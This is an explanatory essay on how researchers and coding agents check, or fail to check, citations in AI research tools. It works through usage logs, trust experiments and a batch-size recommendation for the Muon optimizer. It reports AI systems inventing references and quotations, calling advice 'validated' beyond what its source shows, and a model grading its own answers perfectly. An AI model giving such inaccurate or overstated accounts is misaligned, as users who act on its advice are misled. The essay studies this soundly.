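In February 2026, Ai2 released the log of Asta's two tools. It contains queries and 432,059 clicks and other actions, all from users who agreed to share them. Haddad and colleagues had a language model label the purpose of 30,000 queries. The table shows some of the most relevant purposes, and a query could have more than one.

| What the user wanted | Report writer (ScholarQA) | Paper finder |
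|---|---|---|
| An overview of a broad topic | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| An explanation of a concept | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| Guidance on methods | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| A comparison | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| A source for a claim | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Research gaps or limitations | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Solutions or new ideas | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Direct requests for advice, meaning guidance on methods, research gaps and new ideas, account for at most 16% of requests to the report writer. Some users wanted citations for text they had already written. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) describes one who pasted in a section of a paper and asked the tool to add papers from three software engineering publications. That user had made the claims before seeing the sources, and may have had little reason to question whether the sources supported them.

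In the report writer, clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper and a link to the paper's page. Users followed a link to a paper's page in only about 5% of reports, compared with at least 15% of result lists in the paper finder.

Between a user's first and fourth query, the rate of opening evidence in the report writer rose by 27%, while the rate of following links in the paper finder fell by 24%. These changes are relative, so a 27% rise would take a rate of 10% to 12.7%. Haddad and colleagues suggest that users of the report writer learn that they can verify claims, while users of the paper finder learn that the result list often gives them enough information. Following fewer links saves time, but it means relying on a language model's description of each paper.

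Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether users check citations. A user may read only the excerpt, or look up the paper in Google Scholar, where Asta can't record it. About half of the report writer's users returned to an earlier report, typically hours later, and may have read some of the papers in between. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes a similar limit in chat records, which capture what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

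Not every click on a citation is an attempt to check a claim. Users followed links in 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated good and 3.9% of those it rated poor. If they clicked mainly because they doubted a claim, the share would probably have been higher for the poor reports. Many may just have wanted to read the paper. Still, the median session with the report writer lasted eight minutes, including about two minutes of waiting for a report, which leaves little time to read the cited papers.

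The general public seems to check even less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 US adults. According to Search Engine Journal, when a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits.

People don't check much more when their task is to judge accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 undergraduates to assess answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including with a chatbot whose references had scored worst for accuracy. The study was small, and the students may have felt able to judge some answers without a source, such as why leaves change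 colour in the fall.

### Citations raise trust, even when they are wrong

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer, and others saw random ones, taken from earlier participants' questions. ChatGPT used neither kind to write its answers.

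Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than valid ones. The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten.

The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and hovering over a number showed a web address. Participants hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), although 42% of participants did so at least once. Without hovering, they could not tell a random citation from a valid one. The lower trust in random citations therefore probably came from the minority who hovered, who may also have become more suspicious of later answers.

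Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. But they chose which citations to check, so the experiment can't show that checking reduced their trust. They may have checked because they were already doubtful, which is how Ding, Facciani and colleagues interpret the result. Participants who had checked a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. An irrelevant citation seems to have lost its benefit once someone checked it, without making the answer less trusted than one with no citation.

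A much larger experiment found no penalty for bad references. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI summaries on nine topics, including inflation, vaccines and gun control. Some participants saw references and others didn't. Those in the reference group saw both valid references and invented or broken ones, so Li and Aral could compare each person's ratings with that person's other ratings:

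$$Y_{iq} = \beta V_{iq} + \lambda_i + \eta_q + \varepsilon_{iq}.$$

Here $Y_{iq}$ is person $i$'s trust in the answer to question $q$, $V_{iq}$ indicates whether the answer's references were valid or invalid, and $\beta$ is the effect of validity. The terms $\lambda_i$ and $\eta_q$ account for differences in trust between people and between topics, and $\varepsilon_{iq}$ is the remaining variation.

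References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid. The increase varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine.

The two experiments may disagree because of how the bad citations looked. A web address taken from someone else's question immediately looks out of place, but the references that language models invent usually look suitable until someone tries to open them.

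Neither experiment tested researchers on questions from their own fields. Li and Aral found that references raised trust less among people with a college degree and people who had worked in technology, so the effect on researchers may be smaller. But these groups already trusted AI answers more.

### Citations that help people spot errors

Citations can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources.

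*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern with a chatbot that analyses data. Its citations open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the program code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow.

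The effort of checking a citation may explain much of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. To check a link, the reader has to leave the answer, open a document and find the relevant passage. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people often skip external links but engage more with evidence shown in place, for instance under a drop-down button. Asta's excerpt cards also show evidence in place, which makes it much easier to catch a claim that the excerpt contradicts. But the system chooses the excerpt, so the reader may not see a limitation stated elsewhere in the paper.

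### What researchers say they do

In interviews, researchers describe far more careful checking than appears in the logs. For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers who use AI for writing. Participants compared AI summaries with the original PDFs. One, who pasted the titles ChatGPT suggested into Google Scholar, said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." Several combined a general chatbot with a tool that links each statement to its place in a paper. Participants found all this slow because they had to keep switching between generating text and verifying it.

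One graduate student in *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026) looked up the references in an astronomy database and found the citations and summaries entirely accurate in "maybe 80% of cases". That student read the relevant sections of every source, while another only skimmed abstracts and figures for obvious errors. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), one participant had stopped using AI to find literature after finding too many invented sources. Another never relied on just one AI tool, for fear of missing studies.

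In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of the 75 researchers who used AI (17.3%) said they cited papers it suggested without reading them. Of all 94 respondents, 41.5% said they copied reference details without checking them. Peer review may not catch the resulting errors, since 23 of the 30 reviewers who answered said they didn't check references thoroughly.

These figures may be too low, because people tend to overstate their diligence. In the same survey, 86.7% said they verified references, which appears to conflict with the 41.5% who reported copying them unchecked. The sample was also small and recruited partly through social media.

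The interviews and the logs can both be accurate. Researchers probably check sources most carefully when the sources will appear in a paper under their names, and much less carefully when they have a quick question about which method to try. In *GhostCite*, 91.5% of respondents held authors mainly responsible for the accuracy of citations. Nobody has a similar responsibility for a recommendation that leads only to an experiment, even though a bad recommendation can waste weeks.

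### Automated scores and real users

Developers often test research tools with simulated users and have a language model score the results. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared these tests with the reactions of real researchers. The team built MyScholarQA, a version of ScholarQA that adapts its reports to the user. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes actions such as adding a section on a topic, and writes a report that follows the ones the user approves.

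In the simulated test, MyScholarQA beat ScholarQA on all five measures of report quality, including citation precision (91.8% against 90.5%) and citation recall (81.4% against 76.9%). Balepur and colleagues then had 21 computer science researchers use it for 90 minutes each, with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, which included statements in the profiles, proposed actions and how the reports carried out those actions.

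Their complaints revealed nine common problems that the automated scores had missed. Profiles often used the wrong technical terms for the person's field or applied something from one paper to all of their work. Many proposed actions were so specific that they would have left out useful information. The most common complaint about the reports was that they were too vague. This is a serious fault in advice, and accurate citations don't fix it.

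Balepur and colleagues also asked four language models to predict which outputs the participants had disliked. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a program that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

The Asta log contains a similar result. A language model's ratings agreed with users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 102 of 138 reports, or 73.9%. But 100 of those reports got a thumbs-up, so predicting a thumbs-up for every report would have been right 72.5% of the time. The model identified only 16 of the 38 reports that got a thumbs-down.

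Language models may be better at comparing the overall quality of two reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5's choice between two AI-written research reports matched an individual expert's 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The test used only ten pairs of reports. It also didn't measure knowledge of what a particular user needs, because an expert can recognise the better report without that knowledge.

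Real users can give good ratings to a report that is wrong. MyScholarQA highlights the passages where it has carried out each requested action. When it highlighted nothing, some participants assumed that the literature contained nothing on the subject, though the system may have failed. As with Omakase, the ratings came before anyone had acted on the advice.

### When the reader is an agent

A coding agent can act on advice within seconds. In Paper Lantern's trial, the agent received the batch-size advice, changed the settings and started a training run, and none of these steps required anyone to open the cited paper.

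Several human checks can disappear when the reader is an agent. A researcher who knows the field might notice that the cited paper is too old to have tested Muon, but a language model won't necessarily compare the dates, even if it can give both. A person who finds a claim surprising may open the source or ask a colleague before spending a week on it. An agent can open sources too, but Walters and colleagues found that models often answer from search snippets alone. A researcher who expects to defend a choice in a paper also has a reason to check it that an agent lacks, and the agent's operator may never see the citation.

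Telling the agent to judge the citations itself is a poor substitute. *GhostCite* gave 13 language models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. The references were probably unusually hard to judge, because they came from a manual review of entries that software had flagged as suspicious. The models' search tools may also have worked differently than in the companies' own products. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, models that could run a link-checking program replaced nearly all their dead links. An agent should therefore look references up with a program rather than rely on its own impression.

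If the agent can measure the result, it can still check the advice automatically. For example, it can train a model for five minutes, see whether the loss has fallen, and undo the change if it didn't help. This tests the advice in the user's own case, which no citation can do, so an unsuitable method will fail even if it comes from an excellent paper. A good method will pass even if its citation is wrong or invented.

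Luck can make useless advice pass as well. Suppose an agent measures its starting model once, then tries 20 changes that have no effect, keeping any that beats the best score so far. If only random variation separates the runs, the second run has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of useless changes it keeps is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{21} \approx 2.6.$$

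Repeating a promising run before keeping the change would remove many of these. Each repeat would take another five minutes. Otherwise, the agent's records will contain two or three papers whose advice appears to have worked, and a person or another agent may later treat those records as evidence.

Even a real improvement shows only that the change helped under the conditions tested, not that the paper's explanation is right or that the gain will last in a longer run or on a larger model. The score may also leave out something that matters. For example, an agent that follows advice to make a program faster will measure the gain in speed but miss a new security flaw unless it tests for one.

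Many recommendations can't be judged quickly by their results. One Asta user asked how often to collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance. If the answer was wrong, the user might not find out until an outbreak had gone unnoticed. If an agent were planning that programme, someone would have to read the cited studies before the agent acted.

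## How can a recommendation be checked against the literature?

Reading every cited study takes longer than most decisions justify, but a user can check the one citation a decision depends on. The seven steps below are ordered from quickest to slowest, so a user can often catch bad advice early.

| Step | What it catches | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the paper exists | An invented reference | A real paper that doesn't support the advice |
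| 2. Find the supporting passage | A claim that isn't in the paper | A passage that is itself wrong |
| 3. Check the version and any retraction | A result that the authors or journal have corrected or withdrawn | An error that nobody has reported |
| 4. Read the conditions of the experiment | An overstated result or a weak baseline | Faults that the authors didn't describe |
| 5. Search for later work | A result that others have contradicted or improved on | Failures that nobody published |
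| 6. Compare with the user's own setting | Evidence from a different kind of model, patient or program | Differences that nobody knows are important |
| 7. Run a small test | Advice that fails in the user's case | Problems that appear only in longer or larger runs |

Only the search for later work is likely to turn up a better method that the system left out.

For example, Paper Lantern advised dividing the learning rate by $\sqrt{2}$ when halving the batch size, and it called this rule "validated" for Muon on models of up to 160 million parameters.

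### Finding the paper

A reader can check that a cited paper exists by searching for its title, which takes seconds. A program can do the same for a whole list of references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that combines a language model with searches of Semantic Scholar. In the paper's test on 100 references known to be fabricated, the tool marked 66 as probably invented and 28 as partial matches, and passed six as real. It caught 66% or 94%, depending on whether partial matches count as caught.

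Neither figure measures how often the tool wrongly flags real papers, which matters a great deal when nearly all references are real. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025, about four of every 1,000 references are invented. A tool that wrongly flagged 5% of real papers (a hypothetical rate) would raise about 50 false alarms in the same 1,000 references. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) notes that several commercial checkers answer only "real" or "fake". It proposes a checker, CiteTracer, with a separate class for unresolved cases, such as an author's nickname, a non-academic source or a small gap in the publication details.

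### Finding the passage

A real paper may not contain the result that a system attributes to it. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a summary that Claude wrote of a paper Illingworth had co-written. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had analysed poems from community workshops and had not measured memory. Even a reader who knew nothing about the subject could have found the error by searching the paper for "27%".

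In the batch-size case, a reader can search for "Muon" in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The paper derives and tests its rule for two other optimizers, Adam and RMSprop, and Muon plays no part in the derivation or the main experiments. The paper is older than Muon, but its date alone doesn't rule out results on Muon, because authors can add them in a later version.

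When the batch size changes from $B$ to $\kappa B$, the rule for Adam is

$$\eta' = \eta\sqrt{\kappa}, \quad \beta_1' = 1 - \kappa(1-\beta_1), \quad \beta_2' = 1 - \kappa(1-\beta_2), \quad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ controls the running average of past gradients (the directions of adjustment that the optimizer computes from each batch), and $\beta_2$ controls the running average of their squares. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the batch size is halved, $\kappa = 1/2$, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes about 0.00071, a $\beta_1$ of 0.9 becomes 0.95, a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 becomes 0.975, and $\epsilon$ grows by 41%.

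Paper Lantern's reply covered the learning rate and $\beta_2$ but left out $\beta_1$ and $\epsilon$. Its formula for $\beta_2$ also has a different form but gives almost the same number. Both differences match a 2025 rule by Marek and colleagues, who scaled $\beta_2$ in this way and kept $\beta_1$ fixed, so the advice may combine two papers under one citation.

The derivation also shows what the rule is for. Adam and RMSprop divide each gradient by an estimate of its typical size. If random differences between batches dominate, that size is roughly the noise level, $\sigma$. After $k$ steps, the parameters have moved in the useful direction by an amount proportional to $k\eta/\sigma$, and their random movement has a variance proportional to $k\eta^2$. Halving the batch size multiplies $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{2}$. If the learning rate falls by the same factor and training takes twice as many steps,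 neither quantity changes:

$$\frac{2k \times \eta/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} = \frac{k\eta}{\sigma}, \qquad 2k \times \left(\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 = k\eta^2.$$

Twice as many steps at half the batch size use the same amount of data, so the rule keeps the result roughly the same and does not predict a better model. The paper supports the learning rate adjustment, but not the idea that smaller batches would help the agent. If they did help, one possible reason is that noise did not dominate at the original batch size. Extra steps could then be useful, but the derivation would no longer apply.

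### Looking for the source of the Muon claim

Three works are possible sources for the remark about Muon, and none of them fits it well.

In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025) used square-root scaling for Muon in image experiments, but as a convention they did not set out to test. They tuned their language model separately at each batch size, and that model has 320 million parameters in the current version of the paper. If this paper was the source, "validated" overstates what they did.

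The figure of 160 million fits a conference poster on changing the batch size during training. The poster includes experiments on a language model of that size and covers spectral optimizers, the family that includes Muon. Its method scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, but it only increases the batch size, while the agent was decreasing it.

Paper Lantern also lists a paper on transferring settings between models for optimizers like Muon, but credits it with a different change, to Muon's momentum (how much of its past direction the optimizer keeps). A reader can't tell which of these works, if any, the claim is based on, and a second citation in the reply would have solved the problem.

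### Checking the version and any retraction

For a preprint, the user can open the arXiv listing without a version number to see the newest version and any withdrawal notice. For a published paper, the publisher's page should show any retraction notice. The Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes for free, also covers retractions from many publishers. A journal's retraction may not appear on arXiv, so it helps to check both the preprint and the published paper.

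The paper by Malladi and colleagues passed peer review for the main track of NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Malladi was still presenting essentially the same rule for Adam in October 2026, which suggests that no correction has changed it.

### Reading the conditions and searching for later work

Malladi and colleagues mostly increased the batch size. Going from 256 to 8,192 images per batch on a standard set of small images changed performance by at most 3%. In larger tests, small-batch and large-batch models differed by at most 1.5% in accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on text. These results support the rule for Adam over a wide range of batch sizes.

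Later theory also supports the square-root rule for Adam. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives it as one of a family of scaling rules for Adam and RMSprop. A user can find such work through a paper's "cited by" list, but should also search for the opposite claim, for example that the rule fails for Muon, because a search for supporting evidence tends to return papers that agree.

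That second search now finds strong evidence. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tested hundreds of scaling rules for Muon and concluded that no principled rule works consistently. Malladi was also the first author of the paper that Paper Lantern cited. The system could not have used the new paper, which appeared in October 2026, about seven months after the company described its trial.

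The table shows what three rules from this work would mean for halving the batch size, starting from a momentum setting of 0.95.

| Basis of the rule for Muon | Learning rate | Momentum | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the random path of training the same | × 0.50 | 0.975 | Unchanged |
| Minimise a theoretical limit on the error | × 0.71 | 0.95 | Unchanged |
| Best overall in the language-model tests | Unchanged | 0.95 | × 0.50 |

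The first row uses the same approach as the cited paper. For Muon, that approach halves the learning rate instead of dividing it by $\sqrt{2}$. Paper Lantern's advice matches the second row, which comes from a different kind of theory.

Dang and colleagues tuned a language model at 128K tokens per batch, then used each scaling rule to choose settings for larger batches. Square-root scaling worked best at 256K and 512K, while leaving the learning rates unchanged worked best at 1M and 2M. On images, square-root scaling was the best rule overall. These results support the advice for a modest change in batch size, but not as a general rule for Muon.

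A simple model helps explain why the best rule changes. With a single parameter, Muon roughly takes a step of size $\eta$ in whichever direction its averaged gradient points. The average movement per token is then proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,\text{erf}\left(a\sqrt{B}\right),$$

where $a$ is larger when the gradient is clearer relative to the noise. The function erf rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. In noisy training, the movement is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{B}$, so keeping it constant requires square-root scaling. When the gradient is clear, erf is close to 1 and the movement is proportional to $\eta/B$, so the learning rate has to change in proportion to the batch size.

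A real network has many directions with different amounts of noise, so one rule may not suit them all. Dang and colleagues found evidence for this when they raised the batch size 16-fold partway through training. They kept small-batch updates in only the 768 directions where the loss curved most sharply, out of about 85 million, and this removed 35% to 59.5% of the short-term loss resulting from the increase for most starting points. Using 768 random directions instead changed that loss by at most 3%.

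### Comparing the evidence with the user's case

The two papers and the agent's runs differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Malladi and colleagues | Dang and colleagues | The agent's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSprop | Muon with AdamW | Muon, probably with Adam |
| Language models | RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT | About 85 million parameters trained by Muon | About 7 million parameters |
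| Training text | Wikipedia and books | Web pages | TinyStories (simple children's stories) |
| Change in batch size | Mostly increases | 128K tokens to as many as 2M | 64K to 16K |
| Held constant | Amount of data | Amount of data | Five minutes of training |

Muon works only on parameters arranged in matrices, and programs usually train the rest with AdamW. Paper Lantern's list of successful changes includes tuning both Muon's momentum and Adam's settings, so the agent's program probably used both optimizers. The citation was appropriate for the Adam part. But the advice was to scale all the agent's learning rates, and the cited paper gives no basis for scaling Muon's.

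The evidence also doesn't cover the direction of the change. Dang and colleagues did not test batches below 128K tokens, and the agent started at 64K. Small batches are noisier, which favours the square-root rule in their simple model, but nobody measured the noise in the agent's runs.

### Running a small test

The agent changed the batch size and the learning rate together, and the model improved. That result doesn't show whether the square-root rule helped, because the smaller batch might have done just as well with the old learning rate. A better test would halve the batch size and try the old learning rate, 0.71 times the old rate, and half the old rate. Running each of these and the original settings three times would take 12 five-minute runs, or one hour.

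If 0.71 clearly did better, the user would have good evidence that the rule works in this program, whether or not the cited paper supported it. Three runs of each may still be too few to detect a small difference. The user should also repeat the comparison before starting a much longer run, since the best learning rate for a five-minute run may not be the best for a two-hour one.

### Checking quotations by program

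Some systems quote the passage that supports each claim, so a program can check whether the quotation is real. In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) built a benchmark of 6,211 questions about 494 papers and tested eight models on 100 of them. Their program removes the errors that come from converting a PDF to text, such as hyphens at line breaks and stray spaces inside words, and then searches the paper for an exact match to each quotation. They chose exact matching over embeddings because an invented quotation on the right topic can have an embedding close to that of a real passage.

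A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the factual accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Quotations found in the paper | Required sections cited | Trick questions with no invented quotation | Accuracy grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 84.3% | 73.9% | 4.80 |
| GLM 4.7 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 4.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.5% | 91.3% | 65.2% | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 90.2% | 78.3% | 4.97 |
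| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% | 4.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 75.5% | 87.0% | 4.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.0% | 63.6% | 47.8% | 4.75 |

The grades are all close to 5, but the program failed to find 15% to 30% of the quotations. Some of those may be close paraphrases or text that the PDF conversion garbled, so the figures don't directly measure how many quotations were invented. The grades are weak evidence because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and expected answers and gave itself a perfect score.

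The trick questions contain a false premise, such as asking about a placebo group in a study that had none. The percentages correspond to 23 questions, so the difference between 87.0% and 78.3% is only two questions. A model passes if it declines to answer or if all its quotations are real, so it could accept the false premise, quote a real but irrelevant sentence and still pass.

Exact matching can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in a paper, but not that it supports the advice. A system could quote the square-root rule for Adam word for word and then recommend it for Muon, a different optimizer.

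*LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to locate this kind of failure. It gives separate scores for naming the right papers, pointing to the right evidence in them and answering correctly. The evidence may be a table, a figure, an equation, a passage of text or a paper's description of earlier work. The main collection has 4,978 questions, about 65% of which need more than one paper.

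The separate scores matter because a model can answer correctly without using the evidence, and a test that scored only answers would give it full credit. While building the collection, Liu and colleagues gave the questions to three models without access to the papers. For 38.1% of the questions they kept, one of the three answered correctly. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since most of the questions are multiple choice.

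The wrong answers included plausible but false numbers, such as gains of 5.75 or 7.9 where a paper reported 2.2. In another case, all three models confused the earlier work that two papers cited with better-known later work on a similar topic. For passages of text, the benchmark requires only the right page, so a system could misread the page and still get credit for finding the evidence.

### Judges that receive only the cited passage

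Other checkers use a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) includes the instructions for one such model, which judges biomedical claims. The model receives a list of claims and a collection of evidence, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. It must use only the evidence provided, not what it learned in training.

This rule stops the judge from approving a claim merely because it sounds familiar. But it also means that the judge can't take account of evidence that nobody gave it. Suppose a judge with these instructions has to assess the claim that square-root scaling works for Muon across training settings. The label it should give depends on what it receives:

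| Evidence given to the judge | Expected label |
|---|---|
| The paper that Paper Lantern cited | Unverifiable |
| Dang and colleagues' results on images | Unverifiable, or supported by a lenient judge |
| Dang and colleagues' overall conclusion | Refuted |

The last two rows come from the same paper, so even a system that cites the right paper can get a favourable verdict by choosing a favourable passage. A more accurate judge would have the same problem, because the missing evidence isn't in its input. The checker therefore needs to run its own search, including for evidence against the claim, and send the judge everything relevant it finds. If the search finds no counter-evidence, the claim may still be wrong, since search systems often miss most of the relevant papers.

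Judges also make mistakes with the evidence they do have. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, automatic labels disagreed with human annotators on about a quarter of sentences. Labels this accurate can help a user decide which claims to check first, but they can't replace checking the most important claim by hand.

### Systems that decline to answer

A system can avoid some bad advice by declining to answer when it has too little evidence. Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, built such a system to answer questions about superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. They collected about 46,000 papers from arXiv and told a small language model to answer only from the passages it received and to decline if those were insufficient.

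They asked 100 questions with each of four search methods: BM25 keyword search, embeddings, the two combined, and the two combined plus data on each paper's materials and temperatures.

| Search method | Questions answered | Answers supported by the passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Embeddings | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Combined | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Combined, with extra data | 16 | 16 | 4 |

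The system declined to answer 84% to 92% of the questions, and most of the answers it did give were wrong. With the extra data, the passages supported all 16 answers, but only four were correct. The passages for the other 12 were genuine but concerned a different sample, compound or kind of transition.

One question was about the critical temperature of niobium diboride, and the reference answer was 9.5 kelvin. The embedding search ranked the right paper second, but the model never received the passage with the answer. It received another passage containing the figure 39.0 and gave that as the temperature. The number may belong to magnesium diboride, a related compound with a critical temperature of about 39 kelvin. A judge that read the passage carelessly could approve this answer, and a user who confirmed only that the paper was about niobium diboride would also miss the error.

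The system also declined questions that it might have answered. BM25 placed the right passage among its top ten results for 23 questions, but the model answered only 12 questions in total, though some of those passages may not have reached it. When the right passage did reach the model, it answered correctly only 12.5% to 33.3% of the time, depending on the search method. The model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, is small and old, so a current one would probably answer more questions and get more of them right.

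How often a system should decline depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth $g$ to the user, a wrong one costs $l$, and the chance of being correct is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$pg > (1-p)l.$$

With 4 correct answers out of 16, $p$ is 0.25, so to justify answering, a correct answer would have to help more than three times as much as a wrong one harms. That might be true for an idea that takes five minutes to test, but not for a material that takes weeks to make. Instead of staying silent, a system that gives cited recommendations can usefully say which part has support. Paper Lantern could have reported that it had a source for Adam but none for Muon.

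### Whether checking is worth the time

There is little direct evidence on how much of the time these tools save is spent on checking. Illingworth routinely asks for the original source, which takes about two minutes per answer. The models in Imran and Solanky's test answered a question in 3 to 30 seconds, so even this quick check takes much longer than answering. Checking everything in a long report is impractical. A typical report from Google's deep research agent contains about 113 web addresses, which would take nearly four hours to check at two minutes each.

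A link checker such as urlhealth or a quotation matcher can do the easiest checks on a whole report, leaving the user with the claims that require reading the sources. The user can then read the sources for the few claims that would change the decision.

Whether to read them depends mainly on what following bad advice would cost. If a fraction $p$ of recommendations are bad, a check catches a fraction $d$ of those, and each one wastes a time $L$, a check that takes a time $c$ saves time on average when

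$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose a two-minute check catches half of the bad recommendations. For a five-minute experiment, the check saves time only if more than 80% of the recommendations are bad, so the user may as well run the experiment. For a project of 103 hours, the average in Si and colleagues' study, the same check saves time if more than about one recommendation in 1,500 is bad. Even a two-hour check, enough to read the paper and search for later work, would save time if more than about 4% were bad.
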